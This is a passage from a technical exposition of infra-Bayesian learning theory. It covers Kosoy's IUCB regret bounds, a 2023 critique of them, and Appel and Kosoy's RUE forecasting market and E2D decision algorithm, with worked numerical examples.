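These methods need a finite list of policies, or of states and actions. Kosoy gives an example with infinitely many arms, in which a city sets the timings of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between the two destinations can depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit model fails because the split has no fixed distribution. Adversarial methods also fail, because a tiny change in the timings may change where everyone drives, so the city may learn little about one timing from the result of a similar one.

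Kosoy's theorem covers hypotheses that give, for each arm, W linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Each hypothesis is a point in a D-dimensional space. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. Anything the equations don't fix may change from day to day.

The algorithm, called IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic within each hypothesis. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and pulls the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough. It then discards the hypotheses that don't fit and repeats.

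The argument for this is simplest when outcomes are not random. If a reward is lower than the chosen hypothesis guaranteed, the outcome violates that hypothesis's equations but satisfies those of the true one. For a given arm and outcome, the equations are also linear in the hypothesis, so the remaining hypotheses must lie in a space with at least one fewer dimension. This can happen at most D times. In every other round, the agent receives at least what the true hypothesis guarantees, because the hypothesis it follows never guarantees less than the true one does.

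With random outcomes, the agent has to estimate averages, and Kosoy proves that its robust regret after T rounds is at most of order

(R/S)·D²·W^(5/6)·√T + D²·C

apart from logarithmic factors. C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. R and S describe the geometry of the hypotheses:

- S is the sine of an angle. The equations define a flat surface such as a line or a plane, and the possible average outcomes are the part of this surface that lies inside the set of all outcomes. If the surface only grazes the edge of that set, S is close to zero. A small error in the measured average can then hide a large error in the guaranteed reward. If the set of outcomes is a ball of radius 1 and the surface passes 0.99 from its centre, S is at least 0.14, so the bound may be about seven times as large as for a surface through the centre.
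- R resembles the condition number of a matrix. It is large if the same deviation in the outcomes violates the equations much more strongly for some arms or hypotheses than for others.

S and R are both moderate in many natural cases. If the hypotheses fix the probabilities of some events in a sequence of n events, each conditional on the events before it, then S is 1 and R is at most 4n. Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only logarithmically with T when a positive gap separates the hypotheses. Such a gap exists, for instance, if the best case for every inferior arm is worse than the worst case for the best arm by at least some fixed amount.

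For a finite set of outcomes, Kosoy states the √T bound with all its constants, which are large. One example is an ordinary bandit whose arms have two possible outcomes, worth −1 and 1, with probabilities that depend on a single unknown number. After 100 million rounds, the bound on the average regret is still above 2, the largest possible regret. After a billion rounds, it is about 0.88.

Some of this looseness is avoidable. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case of Kosoy's setting, an older algorithm has a bound proportional to D instead of D². Appel and Kosoy published improved bounds for the imprecise case in 2025. But Kosoy's lower bounds show that any upper bound in these parameters must include D, R and S. Whether W is also necessary is an open question. The thesis does not analyse computing time, so it also remains open when IUCB can run efficiently.

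The theorem does not cover hypotheses such as "arm A pays at least 0.7," because they are inequalities. A disappointing reward rules out some of them but need not reduce the number of dimensions. With two arms this causes no difficulty, but with infinitely many it can be fatal. In one of Kosoy's examples, where the arms form a sphere in D dimensions, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

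T^((D−3)/(D−1))

in the limiting case where the hypotheses become inequalities. For D = 21, this is T^0.9, so reducing the average regret by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many rounds.

### The 2023 critique

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written in 2023 by a scholar in SERI MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research, concludes that the guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments are "pretty weak", although the theory may be a step in the right direction. It accepts that the theorems are correct. Its critique concerns how an agent with low robust regret behaves when its hypotheses only partly describe the world.

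Suppose the agent that takes b while the observations alternate now loses 1 when it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0, and still loses 0.1 when it takes b. In the alternating world, it loses an average of 0.5 per round from the observations and wastes another 0.1 on b. But under a hypothesis that leaves the observations completely open, the worst case is a 1 in every round, which is a loss of at least 1 per round. An adversary would never choose the alternating sequence, because the agent would then lose only 0.6 per round. Under a hypothesis that limits the probability of a 1 in each round, the adversary can't keep the alternation going for long. The agent can therefore keep taking b while the observations alternate and still have low robust regret.

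A hypothesis about alternating sequences would fix this, but the agent might have a similar habit for a sequence that none of its hypotheses describes. The critique's example has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No process with finitely many states produces this sequence, so a classical learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state processes may fail on it.

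Infra-Bayesianism does better here. One simple imprecise hypothesis is that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, with the other positions left unspecified. In the worst case, those others, two thirds of all positions, all have a 1, and the loss is 0.667 per round. The square-free sequence has a 1 in only 60.8% of positions, but if the agent also wasted 0.1 per round on it, the total loss would be 0.708. This exceeds the worst case of 0.667, so an agent with low robust regret under this hypothesis cannot waste that much on the square-free sequence. An inexact hypothesis is enough to rule out the waste if its worst-case loss exceeds the loss from the sequence's 1s by less than the amount wasted.

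The critique's main objection is that nobody knows which hypotheses are detailed enough for this in the real world. In its example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it can't predict. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more than avoiding a burn, the agent can touch the stove and still do as well as its hypotheses guaranteed, so the bound doesn't rule this out. The agent that wastes pulls on an empty arm also satisfies its bound because it earns more than its hypotheses guaranteed.

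Adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove does not solve the problem, according to the critique, because one has to specify the period over which to average. For any fixed period, the world may contain longer and longer runs of good and bad luck that violate the limit. Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either, because the hypothesis would then depend on how long the agent lives. Another hypothesis of that kind might be that the stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, which the agent could test only by giving up half its life.

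In a further example, an agent maximizes expected reward under a prior. Its observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of 0s if the agent takes action b until a certain round. The promise turns out to be false, and a new message appears. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such messages are true, and few other hypotheses predict any Morse code, the agent may obey the messages for a substantial part of its life. This can happen to both classical and infra-Bayesian agents.

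According to the critique itself, such a prior is contrived, and one favouring simple hypotheses might avoid the problem. But a prior favouring simple hypotheses might also help a classical agent. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the even-numbered bits of a sequence if they are always the same, whether or not the odd-numbered bits follow a computable rule. Kosoy had used patterns of this kind to argue that Bayesian learning is not enough. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the result does not contradict that argument for agents that can be run.

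A commenter, apparently Kosoy, replied that an agent may have to touch the stove to explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish, though their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. The critic answered that this agent had finished exploring and had already burned itself many times, and found it odd that good weather could remove the guarantee.

The commenter conceded that the regret bound does not exclude this behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms would exclude it. An algorithm like IUCB follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if a plausible hypothesis favours it. This is a good defence of the algorithms, but it means the bound alone does not describe what is good about them.

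The commenter then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis includes a little noise. The commenter soon withdrew it, because two imprecise hypotheses can both be true and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way this might help. The commenter also thought it likely that a prior could be both rich and tractable, citing the success of simple deep learning algorithms in many fields.

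### Beliefs about the outputs of programs

The hypotheses so far concern what happens to the agent, whereas logical uncertainty concerns the outputs of computations. Kosoy addressed these in 2021 with an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses are imprecise beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs together. For example, an agent can be uncertain what a program outputs but believe that a certain computer will display the answer. From such a belief, the theory derives which programs the world is running. Roughly, a program is running if a different output would have meant a different physical state. The agent's goals can then refer to these programs as well as its own observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the theory as the basis for a hypothetical method of making an AI system learn and act on its user's values. None of the regret bounds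 described here covers infra-Bayesian physicalism. They apply to rewards that depend on observed states and outcomes, and do not limit how long an agent takes to form good beliefs about programs it has not run.

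## 2025: A prediction market with explicit error bounds

Kosoy's 2017 forecasting method used a market to combine incomplete models, but its guarantee held only in the limit. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy gave explicit error bounds for a market of this kind. Their algorithm, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), makes forecasts for an agent that must choose actions. It draws on logical induction, the 2017 method and an older technique called defensive forecasting.

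In each round, the agent picks an action and then observes one of finitely many outcomes. The action and outcome determine a reward between 0 and 1. As in the earlier bandit problems, a hypothesis assigns to each action an imprecise belief, which is a convex set of distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution stays within this set, even if it varies from round to round. Before each round, RUE forecasts a single distribution over outcomes for every possible action.

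### The distance from a forecast to a set

RUE measures errors by the Hellinger distance D. For two distributions p and q, its square is

D²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(o)·q(o))

where the sum covers all outcomes o. The result is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 or 1, and that p gives 1 a probability of 0.5 while q gives it 0.8. Then

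D² = 1 − √(0.5 × 0.8) − √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.051

The probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most √2 times D, which is 0.32 here. The actual difference is 0.3.

The distance from a forecast p to a set S is the distance to the nearest member of S:

D²(p → S) = min over q in S of D²(p, q)

Under the hypothesis that outcome 1 has a probability of at least 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 has no error and a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.051.

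Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from one set to another at the member of the first set that is farthest from the second. This distance can differ by direction. The set containing only 0.5 lies inside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so its distance to that range is zero. The squared distance from the range to the set is about 0.005. A forecast can therefore be more specific than a hypothesis without counting as wrong.

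### Inaccuracy and optimism

The inaccuracy of the forecasts relative to a true hypothesis is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared distance from the forecast to the hypothesis's set. If the agent chooses its action at random, each round contributes the average squared distance over the agent's possible actions.

An agent that acts on the forecasts needs more than low inaccuracy. Suppose the hypothesis is that a bandit arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm's true average is 0.8. Forecasts of 0.9 satisfy the hypothesis, so their inaccuracy is zero, but they overestimate the average payoff by 0.1 in every round. This can't happen with precise hypotheses, because a forecast close to the only permitted distribution must also be close to the truth.

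Appel and Kosoy therefore define a second error, optimism, as the total predicted reward minus the total expected reward under the actual distributions. They warn that the optimism of a simple method, such as averaging past outcomes, may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The bettors and their bets

RUE keeps a list of bettors whose wealth adds up to 1:

- Each of the N hypotheses has a bettor, which starts with 1/(2N) and profits on average if its hypothesis is true and the forecast violates it.
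- A pessimistic bettor starts with almost 1/2 and profits when the forecast promises more reward than the agent receives.
- A uniform bettor, whose hypothesis is that all outcomes are equally likely, starts with a tiny amount and keeps every forecast probability above zero.

Let w be a bettor's current wealth, let S be the set its hypothesis assigns to the action, and let s be the fraction of its wealth that the pessimist stakes. For each action, the forecast is the distribution p that minimizes

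Σ w·2D²(p → S) + (pessimist's wealth)·s·(expected reward under p)

where the sum covers all bettors except the pessimist. The forecast is thus a compromise that lies closest to the hypotheses of the wealthiest bettors, with a slight preference for low rewards.

After the agent acts and observes outcome o, RUE multiplies each bettor's wealth by a factor. For a bettor with a hypothesis, the factor is

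√(q(o)/p(o)) + D²(p → S)

where q is the member of S nearest to p. If the forecast already satisfies the hypothesis, q equals p and the factor is 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses. For the pessimist, the factor is

1 + s·(predicted reward − actual reward)

If the pessimist were the only bettor, the market would always forecast the lowest possible reward. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first presented in 2005) describes a similar failure. If the only test is whether forecasts of a yes-or-no event are too low on average, the forecaster can pass by always announcing a probability of 1. In RUE, the other bettors prevent the market from failing this way because they profit when the forecast becomes too pessimistic for a true hypothesis.

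### Two rounds by hand

Suppose there is one action, the outcome is 0 or 1, and the market has two hypotheses. Under A, the probability of 1 is at least 0.8, and under B it is at most 0.2. If the reward is always the same, the pessimist's wealth never changes, so we can leave the pessimist out. We can also ignore the uniform bettor's tiny wealth and give each of the other two bettors $0.50.

In the first round, the two bettors pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the forecast is 0.5. The nearest permitted probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and both squared distances are 0.051. If the outcome is 1, the factors are

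A: √(0.8/0.5) + 0.051 ≈ 1.316

B: √(0.2/0.5) + 0.051 ≈ 0.684

A now has $0.658 and B has $0.342, which still add up to $1.

For the second forecast, calculate the average of √q(o) for each outcome, weighted by wealth:

outcome 1: 0.658 × √0.8 + 0.342 × √0.2 ≈ 0.7415

outcome 0: 0.658 × √0.2 + 0.342 × √0.8 ≈ 0.6001

The minimum is where the probabilities are proportional to the squares of these numbers, which are 0.5499 and 0.3601, so the forecast for 1 is 0.604. The squared distance is now 0.023 for A and 0.090 for B. If the outcome is 1 again, the factors are 1.174 and 0.665.

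| | Forecast for 1 | Outcome | A's wealth | B's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $0.500 | $0.500 |
| Round 1 | 0.500 | 1 | $0.658 | $0.342 |
| Round 2 | 0.604 | 1 | $0.773 | $0.227 |

If the second outcome had been 0, A would have had $0.483 and B $0.517, again a total of $1. The square roots in RUE's factors make it adjust more slowly than a Bayesian learner choosing between the exact probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. That learner would have had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 after the first round and a forecast of 0.68.

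The pessimist has only a small effect on any one forecast. For example, consider the case where the reward is 1 for outcome 1 and 0 for outcome 0. If the pessimist holds half of all the wealth and the agent plans for 10,000 rounds, the first forecast falls from 0.5 to about 0.496.

### Why total wealth stays constant

The forecast minimizes a smooth function, so a small shift in any direction leaves the function unchanged to first order. Take the shift that moves the forecast p directly away from certainty in some outcome o. For a bettor with a hypothesis, the term 2D²(p, q) then changes at the rate

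√(q(o)/p(o)) − Σ √(p(o′)·q(o′))

where the sum covers all outcomes o′. This sum equals 1 − D², so the rate is the bettor's factor for outcome o, minus 1. The nearest member q may also move as p does, but this has no first-order effect because q already minimizes the distance. The pessimist's term changes at the rate s·(predicted reward − actual reward), which is also its factor minus 1.

At the minimum, the wealth-weighted sum of these rates is zero, so the wealth-weighted average factor is exactly 1. Since this holds for every o, no outcome changes the total wealth.

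The argument requires the forecast to give every outcome a positive probability, and the uniform bettor ensures that it does. If the forecast gave some outcome zero probability, moving a small probability x to that outcome would reduce the uniform bettor's term by an amount of order √x and increase the other terms by at most order x. For small enough x, the total would fall, so the original forecast could not have minimized it.

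### From constant wealth to a bound on error

Total wealth is 1, so no bettor can have more than that. A true hypothesis's bettor starts with 1/(2N), so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2N. Each inaccurate forecast helps that wealth grow, which limits the number of such forecasts.

To make this precise, let dₜ be the squared distance from the forecast to the true hypothesis in round t. The proof bounds the average of 1 divided by the bettor's factor. Dropping D² from the factor can only make this average larger, and leaves √(p(o)/q(o)). If q is the actual distribution, the average of this is

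Σ q(o)·√(p(o)/q(o)) = Σ √(p(o)·q(o)) = 1 − dₜ

If the actual distribution is another member of the set, the average is no higher, because the set is convex and q is its nearest member. In the first round of the example, the average is 0.949 if the actual probability of 1 is 0.8, and 0.830 if it is 0.95.

Since 1 − dₜ is at most e^(−dₜ), the quantity

e^(d₁ + … + dₜ) / (bettor's wealth after t rounds)

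cannot increase on average. It starts at 2N. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it exceeds 2N/δ after T rounds is at most δ. Otherwise, since the bettor's wealth is at most 1,

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ ln(2N/δ)

The bound on optimism comes from the pessimist, which can only double its wealth. Let gₜ be the reward predicted in round t minus the reward received. The inequality ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² holds for x between −1/2 and 1/2, and Vovk and colleagues use it in the same way. It gives

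s·(g₁ + … + g_T) − s²·T ≤ ln 2

The sum of the gₜ is thus at most ln 2/s + s·T. The stake s = √(ln 2/T) minimizes this bound, giving 2√(T·ln 2). The optimism is measured against expected rewards rather than received ones, so the final bound needs an extra term for the random difference between the two. Appel and Kosoy obtain this term from Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random deviations can drift.

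### The bounds in numbers

Their Theorem 2 states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ for each bound,

inaccuracy ≤ ln(2N/δ)

optimism ≤ √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2·ln(1/δ)))

For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the total inaccuracy is at most ln 200,000, or about 12.2. The total optimism is at most 100 × (1.67 + 3.03), or about 470 (0.047 per round). The bound on optimism requires at least three rounds and holds only in the limit as the uniform bettor's starting wealth tends to zero. If that bettor starts with 0.001, the bound rises by about 0.24.

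The bound on inaccuracy does not grow with T, so it works like a mistake bound. A forecast of 0.5 or less when the probability is at least 0.8 adds at least 0.051 to the inaccuracy. With only one action, this can happen in at most 237 rounds, however long the market runs. The bound also limits the average difference between the forecast and the nearest permitted distribution. For any event, this difference is at most √(2 × 12.2/10,000), or about 0.05, after 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.005 after a million.

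In the 2017 example where each odd-numbered bit copies the one before it, RUE can treat each pair of bits as one outcome, with the hypothesis that only 00 and 11 are possible. A forecast that gives these two a total probability of 1/2 or less has a squared distance of at least 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. With 1,000 hypotheses, such forecasts can occur in at most 41 rounds.

The logarithm of N appears because wealth grows by multiplication. Doubling the number of hypotheses halves each bettor's starting wealth, so a bettor needs one more doubling to hold all the wealth, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the bound. With a million hypotheses, the bound rises only from 12.2 to 19.1. Unlike the bandit methods whose regret grows with √N, RUE updates every bettor after each outcome, not just the one whose advice the agent followed. The same proof works when bettors start with different amounts. If a true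 hypothesis's bettor starts with w, the bound is ln(1/(w·δ)), which is pointwise, like the bound for experts with unequal weights.

The first bound requires a true hypothesis on the list, and holds for each one if there are several. The proof of the second bound does not rely on there being one. Of the 470, about 167 covers the difference between predicted and received rewards in any possible sequence, and the other 303 allows for luck.

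### Infinitely many hypotheses

If infinitely many hypotheses started with equal amounts, each amount would be zero, so Appel and Kosoy use covering numbers for this case. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within a distance ε of one of them, for every action. This distance is two-sided, so each hypothesis's set must be close to the other's.

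A hypothesis close to the true one may still be false. For example, if the probability of 1 is always at least 0.798, the hypothesis "at least 0.8" may be wrong. The remedy is to enlarge each hypothesis's set in the cover to include all distributions within ε of it. If the true hypothesis lies within ε of one in the cover, the enlarged version contains it and so is also true. RUE then runs on this finite list of enlarged hypotheses. This method requires imprecise hypotheses, because a hypothesis limited to one distribution per action cannot be enlarged.

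The inaccuracy relative to the original true hypothesis is then at most

2·ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8T·ε²

for the best choice of ε, and the bound on optimism stays the same. For example, take all hypotheses of the form "the probability of 1 is at least c," for every c between 0 and 1. For 10,000 rounds, the best ε is about 0.0035, and 158 suitably spaced values of c cover the class. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 21.7. For a million rounds, a finer cover of 1,571 values raises it to about 26.3.

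More generally, if the covering number grows like (1/ε)^m, where m acts as the dimension of the class, the bound is of order ln(1/δ) + m·ln T. Some natural classes have infinite dimension, and these require a different estimator or an adequate smaller class.

### What the market shares with logical induction

RUE and the logical induction algorithm LIA both set prices so that their bettors can't make money as a group, which limits what any one of them can win. LIA caps the winnings of trader k with budget b at 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, and in RUE the corresponding cap is 2N times a bettor's starting wealth. RUE's bettors always stake amounts in proportion to their wealth, so the cap leads directly to a logarithmic bound on error. In LIA, whether the cap leads to such a bound depends on how each trader bets.

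The two algorithms find their prices differently. Because a trader in LIA can use any continuous strategy, Garrabrant and colleagues need Brouwer's theorem and a brute-force search. Vovk and colleagues forecast one yes-or-no event at a time, so they only need to find the price at which one continuous betting strategy switches from buying to selling. In their experiments, they did this by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. RUE's bettors follow a fixed formula, and the function that sets the prices is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum and a program can find it by moving downhill.

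Each round still requires a calculation for every bettor and a forecast for every action. If the hypotheses were all the programs shorter than 100 bits, the bound on inaccuracy would be only about 75, but no computer could keep track of 10³⁰ bettors. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency. RUE also requires the number of rounds to be known in advance, because the pessimist's stake depends on it.

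To get its bounds, RUE gives up three parts of logical induction. The first is the ability to price logical sentences, including sentences about the market's own prices. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the nth sentence in a sequence states that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price tends to 80 cents as n grows. RUE prices only the outcomes of the next round, so it cannot express a question about its own forecasts or a general claim such as Goldbach's conjecture. Its hypotheses also can't refer to earlier rounds, so a pattern that spans several observations has to fit inside one round, as with the pairs of bits. Kosoy's 2017 method, by contrast, forecasts the entire future.

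RUE also does not use deduction. Every bet pays out at the end of the round, so its bettors never have to wait for a proof as LIA's traders do. Limiting a bettor's growth therefore also limits the errors over all rounds. Paying out every round is a large part of why the bounds are possible, but it excludes any question whose answer is not available by the end of the round.

Finally, RUE does not compete with all polynomial-time traders. Its user must supply the hypotheses, and if all of them are false, the bound on inaccuracy does not apply. A logical inductor does not need a user to supply hypotheses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* states that for an infinite string of bits that the axioms leave undetermined, a logical inductor's limiting prices do at least as well, up to a constant factor, as a universal mixture of all computable predictors.

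The bound on inaccuracy is also limited when the outcomes are results of computations. Suppose each round reveals another remote digit of π. The hypothesis that every digit has a probability of 10% is false in Appel and Kosoy's sense, because each digit is already determined and its actual distribution gives one value a probability of 100%. A true hypothesis must allow certainty in every digit that occurs. If all ten occur, the only convex set that allows this contains every distribution, so the hypothesis rules out nothing. Logical induction has a theorem for this case, which shows that the price of each digit tends to 10 cents. In RUE, total wealth remains constant for any sequence, including the digits of π, so the bettor with the 10% hypothesis can never multiply its wealth by more than 2N. But Theorem 2 does not convert this limit on wealth into a bound on how far the forecasts stray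 from 10%.

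## 2025 and 2026: From accurate prediction to regret bounds for decisions

As the five-and-ten example showed, an agent with accurate forecasts can still make bad decisions if it never tests the alternative. It has to choose actions that are either rewarding or informative. The paper in which Appel and Kosoy present RUE also gives a rule for this choice, and bounds the robust regret of an agent that follows it. The rule adapts a theory of ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning, in which every hypothesis gives one exact distribution for each action.

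### The decision-estimation coefficient

The central quantity in that theory is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021. It measures how much reward an agent may have to give up in one round while learning almost nothing. Foster, Golowich and Han define a version with a cutoff ε in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023).

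Let F be the current forecast and H a hypothesis. F(a) and H(a) are their distributions over outcomes for action a, f_H(a) is the expected reward under H, and V(H) is the highest expected reward that any action has under H. The agent draws its action from a distribution p. The coefficient is

dec(ε, F) = min over p of max over H of [ V(H) − E f_H(a) ]

where H ranges only over the hypotheses that satisfy

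E D²(F(a), H(a)) ≤ ε²

Here E is the average over actions drawn from p, and D is the Hellinger distance. If a hypothesis meets this condition, the agent can hardly tell its outcomes from the forecast. The agent may not discover that such a hypothesis is true, so it should choose p so that it loses little if the hypothesis is true. It can accept a larger loss in a single round under other hypotheses, because it will soon notice if one of them is true.

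For example, suppose the forecast is that arms A and B each pay 1 half the time, but one arm may actually pay with a slightly higher probability, 0.5 + Δ. The squared distance between the two probabilities is about Δ²/2. An agent that picks an arm at random pulls the better arm in half the rounds, so the average squared distance is Δ²/4, and the condition allows Δ to be as large as 2ε. The agent pulls the wrong arm in the other half and so loses Δ/2 per round on average, which is at most ε. The coefficient for this forecast is therefore about ε. Pulling A more often would increase the coefficient, because if B were the better arm, its advantage would be harder to detect and the agent would lose more reward.

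Foster and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is at least T times the coefficient at ε = √(1/T) and at most T times the coefficient at ε = √(ln N/T). Here N is the number of hypotheses, and the coefficient is taken at the worst forecast. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, both bounds grow like √T. The gap between the bounds comes from the difficulty of estimating which hypothesis is true. These results assume realizability.

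### A softer cutoff for imprecise hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy make three changes so that the coefficient works for imprecise hypotheses. The first replaces the distance between two distributions with the one-way distance from the forecast to the hypothesis's set, because an environment that satisfies the hypothesis can behave exactly like any forecast inside the set.

The second change is to the reward being subtracted. Under an imprecise hypothesis, f_H(a) is only the worst-case reward, and the agent may receive more. Appel and Kosoy therefore subtract f_F(a), the reward predicted by the forecast, and use the bound on optimism to relate predicted rewards to actual ones.

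The third change softens the cutoff. The algorithm of Foster and colleagues did not extend well to imprecise hypotheses, mainly because it gave no guarantee for hypotheses beyond the cutoff. The "fuzzy" coefficient counts such hypotheses with a reduced weight:

fuzzy dec(ε, F) = min over p of max over μ of E[ V(H) − f_F(a) ]

subject to E[ D²(F(a) → H(a)) ] ≤ ε²

Here μ gives each hypothesis a weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and E averages over actions and takes the weighted sum over hypotheses. A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of 1/2, so the coefficient bounds half of the agent's possible loss under that hypothesis. At a squared distance of 100ε², the coefficient bounds one hundredth of the loss.

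The fuzzy coefficient is also the smallest value, over all γ > 0, of

max(offset(γ), 0) + γ·ε²

where offset(γ) is the minimum over p of the maximum over H of

V(H) − E f_F(a) − γ·E D²(F(a) → H(a))

The higher γ is, the more reward the agent will give up for a given amount of information.

The offset form makes the coefficient easy to bound for a bandit with two arms that each pay 0 or 1. Suppose every hypothesis states that one particular arm pays at least c on average. Let b be the lower of the two forecast payoffs, and b + g the higher. The agent pulls the arm with the lower forecast with probability

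q = 1/(2 + 2γg)

Consider a hypothesis that predicts a reward of c from this arm. If d is the distance from the forecast to the hypothesis, c exceeds b by at most √2·d. The penalty for information is γ·q·d², and √2·d − γ·q·d² is at most 1/(2γq), which equals 1/γ + g. The agent's predicted reward is (1 − q)·g above b, so c minus both that reward and the penalty is at most 1/γ + q·g. This is below 1.5/γ because q·g is less than 1/(2γ). A similar calculation gives the same limit for hypotheses about the other arm, and the best choice of γ then gives a fuzzy coefficient of at most 2.45ε for every forecast.

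At ε = 0.035, the best γ is about 35. The agent pulls each arm half the time if the two forecasts are equal. It pulls the arm with the lower forecast 29% of the time if they differ by 0.02, and 6% of the time if they differ by 0.2.

### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. It needs an estimator such as RUE, along with the estimator's bound on total inaccuracy, β. With ε² set to β/T, each round has four steps:

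1. Get a forecast for every action from the estimator.
2. Find the distribution p that attains the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient, using only the hypotheses not yet eliminated.
3. Draw an action from p and observe the outcome.
4. Eliminate every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the forecasts so far, averaged over the agent's possible actions, exceeds β.

A true hypothesis survives all T rounds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, because the estimator's inaccuracy relative to it stays below β. Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 then states that, for every true hypothesis,

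robust regret ≤ 2T·(fuzzy coefficient) + α + 2T·δ

where α is the bound on optimism and the coefficient is for the worst possible forecast.

The factor of 2 follows from the soft cutoff. Let dₜ be the average squared distance from the forecast to the true hypothesis in round t. A weight of 1, or of ε²/dₜ if that is smaller, satisfies the constraint. The amount by which the predicted reward falls short of V(H) is therefore at most

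coefficient × (1 + dₜ/ε²)

Over T rounds, the 1 sums to T. The dₜ sum to at most β, so the other part sums to at most β/ε², which also equals T. The optimism bound covers the difference between predicted and actual rewards. The last term covers the case where one of the estimator's two bounds fails, which happens with probability at most 2δ and adds at most T to the regret.

The two-armed bandit with 500 values of c for each arm has 1,000 hypotheses. Over 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.01, RUE's bounds are β = 12.2 and α = 470, so ε is 0.035. The three terms are about 1,710, 470 and 200, for a total of about 2,400, or 0.24 per round. Over a million rounds with δ = 0.001, the bound falls to 0.026 per round. Methods for adversarial bandits have smaller bounds when there are only two arms, but E2D also works when there are too many policies to test separately.

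### How tight the bounds are

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower limit on the regret of any algorithm, but it is further from the upper bound than in the classical theory. Ignoring the difficulty of estimation, the two compare as follows:

| Fuzzy coefficient scales as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

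After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000, so in the second case the regret of the best possible algorithm is known only to within a wide range.

If the coefficient scales as ε^q, the upper bound has exponent 1 − q/2 and the lower bound has exponent about 1 − q/(2 − 2q). For q = 0.1, these are 0.95 and 0.944. Both exponents approach 1 as q approaches zero, so problems with q near zero are the hardest under both bounds.

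This is enough to determine which problems are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. E2D achieves such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and there is an estimator whose errors also grow no faster than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

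Failing this test does not rule out learning in the limit. Suppose the coefficient is 1/ln(1/ε) and ε is 1/√T. The coefficient is about 0.14 after a million rounds and 0.07 after a trillion. The average regret can still tend to zero, which would satisfy an asymptotic guarantee, but halving the bound requires squaring the number of rounds.

### Two applications

The first application is to linear bandits with imprecise hypotheses, the setting of Kosoy's IUCB algorithm and its traffic-light example. If the hypotheses form a space of dimension Z, the fuzzy coefficient is proportional to √Z·ε, apart from a logarithm and factors that describe the geometry. Estimation adds another √Z, because β is proportional to Z·ln T and ε is √(β/T). Multiplying by T gives

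T × √Z × √(Z/T) = Z·√T

Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to Z², so for a space of 20 dimensions the new bound is about 20 times smaller. The new bound grows with the dimension at the same rate as the standard bound for ordinary linear bandits, and it does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes.

The second application is to decision processes with finitely many states and imprecise hypotheses, which Tian and colleagues' method also covers. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may react to its past behaviour in ways it can't predict.

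The hypotheses form an infinite-dimensional class, which RUE can't handle directly. Appel and Kosoy replace each one with a simpler hypothesis that has one recommended action for each state at each step. The simpler hypothesis is only that this action secures at least a certain amount, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. It is true whenever the original is, and an agent with low regret under it also has low regret under the original.

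For episodes of L steps with S states and A actions, the coefficient is proportional to √(LSA)·ε, and β is of order L·S², apart from logarithms. The regret over T episodes is therefore of order

T × √(LSA) × √(LS²/T) = L·√(S³·A·T)

Here the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. On the same scale, the bound of Tian and colleagues is of order L·(S·A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). It grows faster with T but more slowly with the number of states. Setting the two equal gives

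T = S⁷·A

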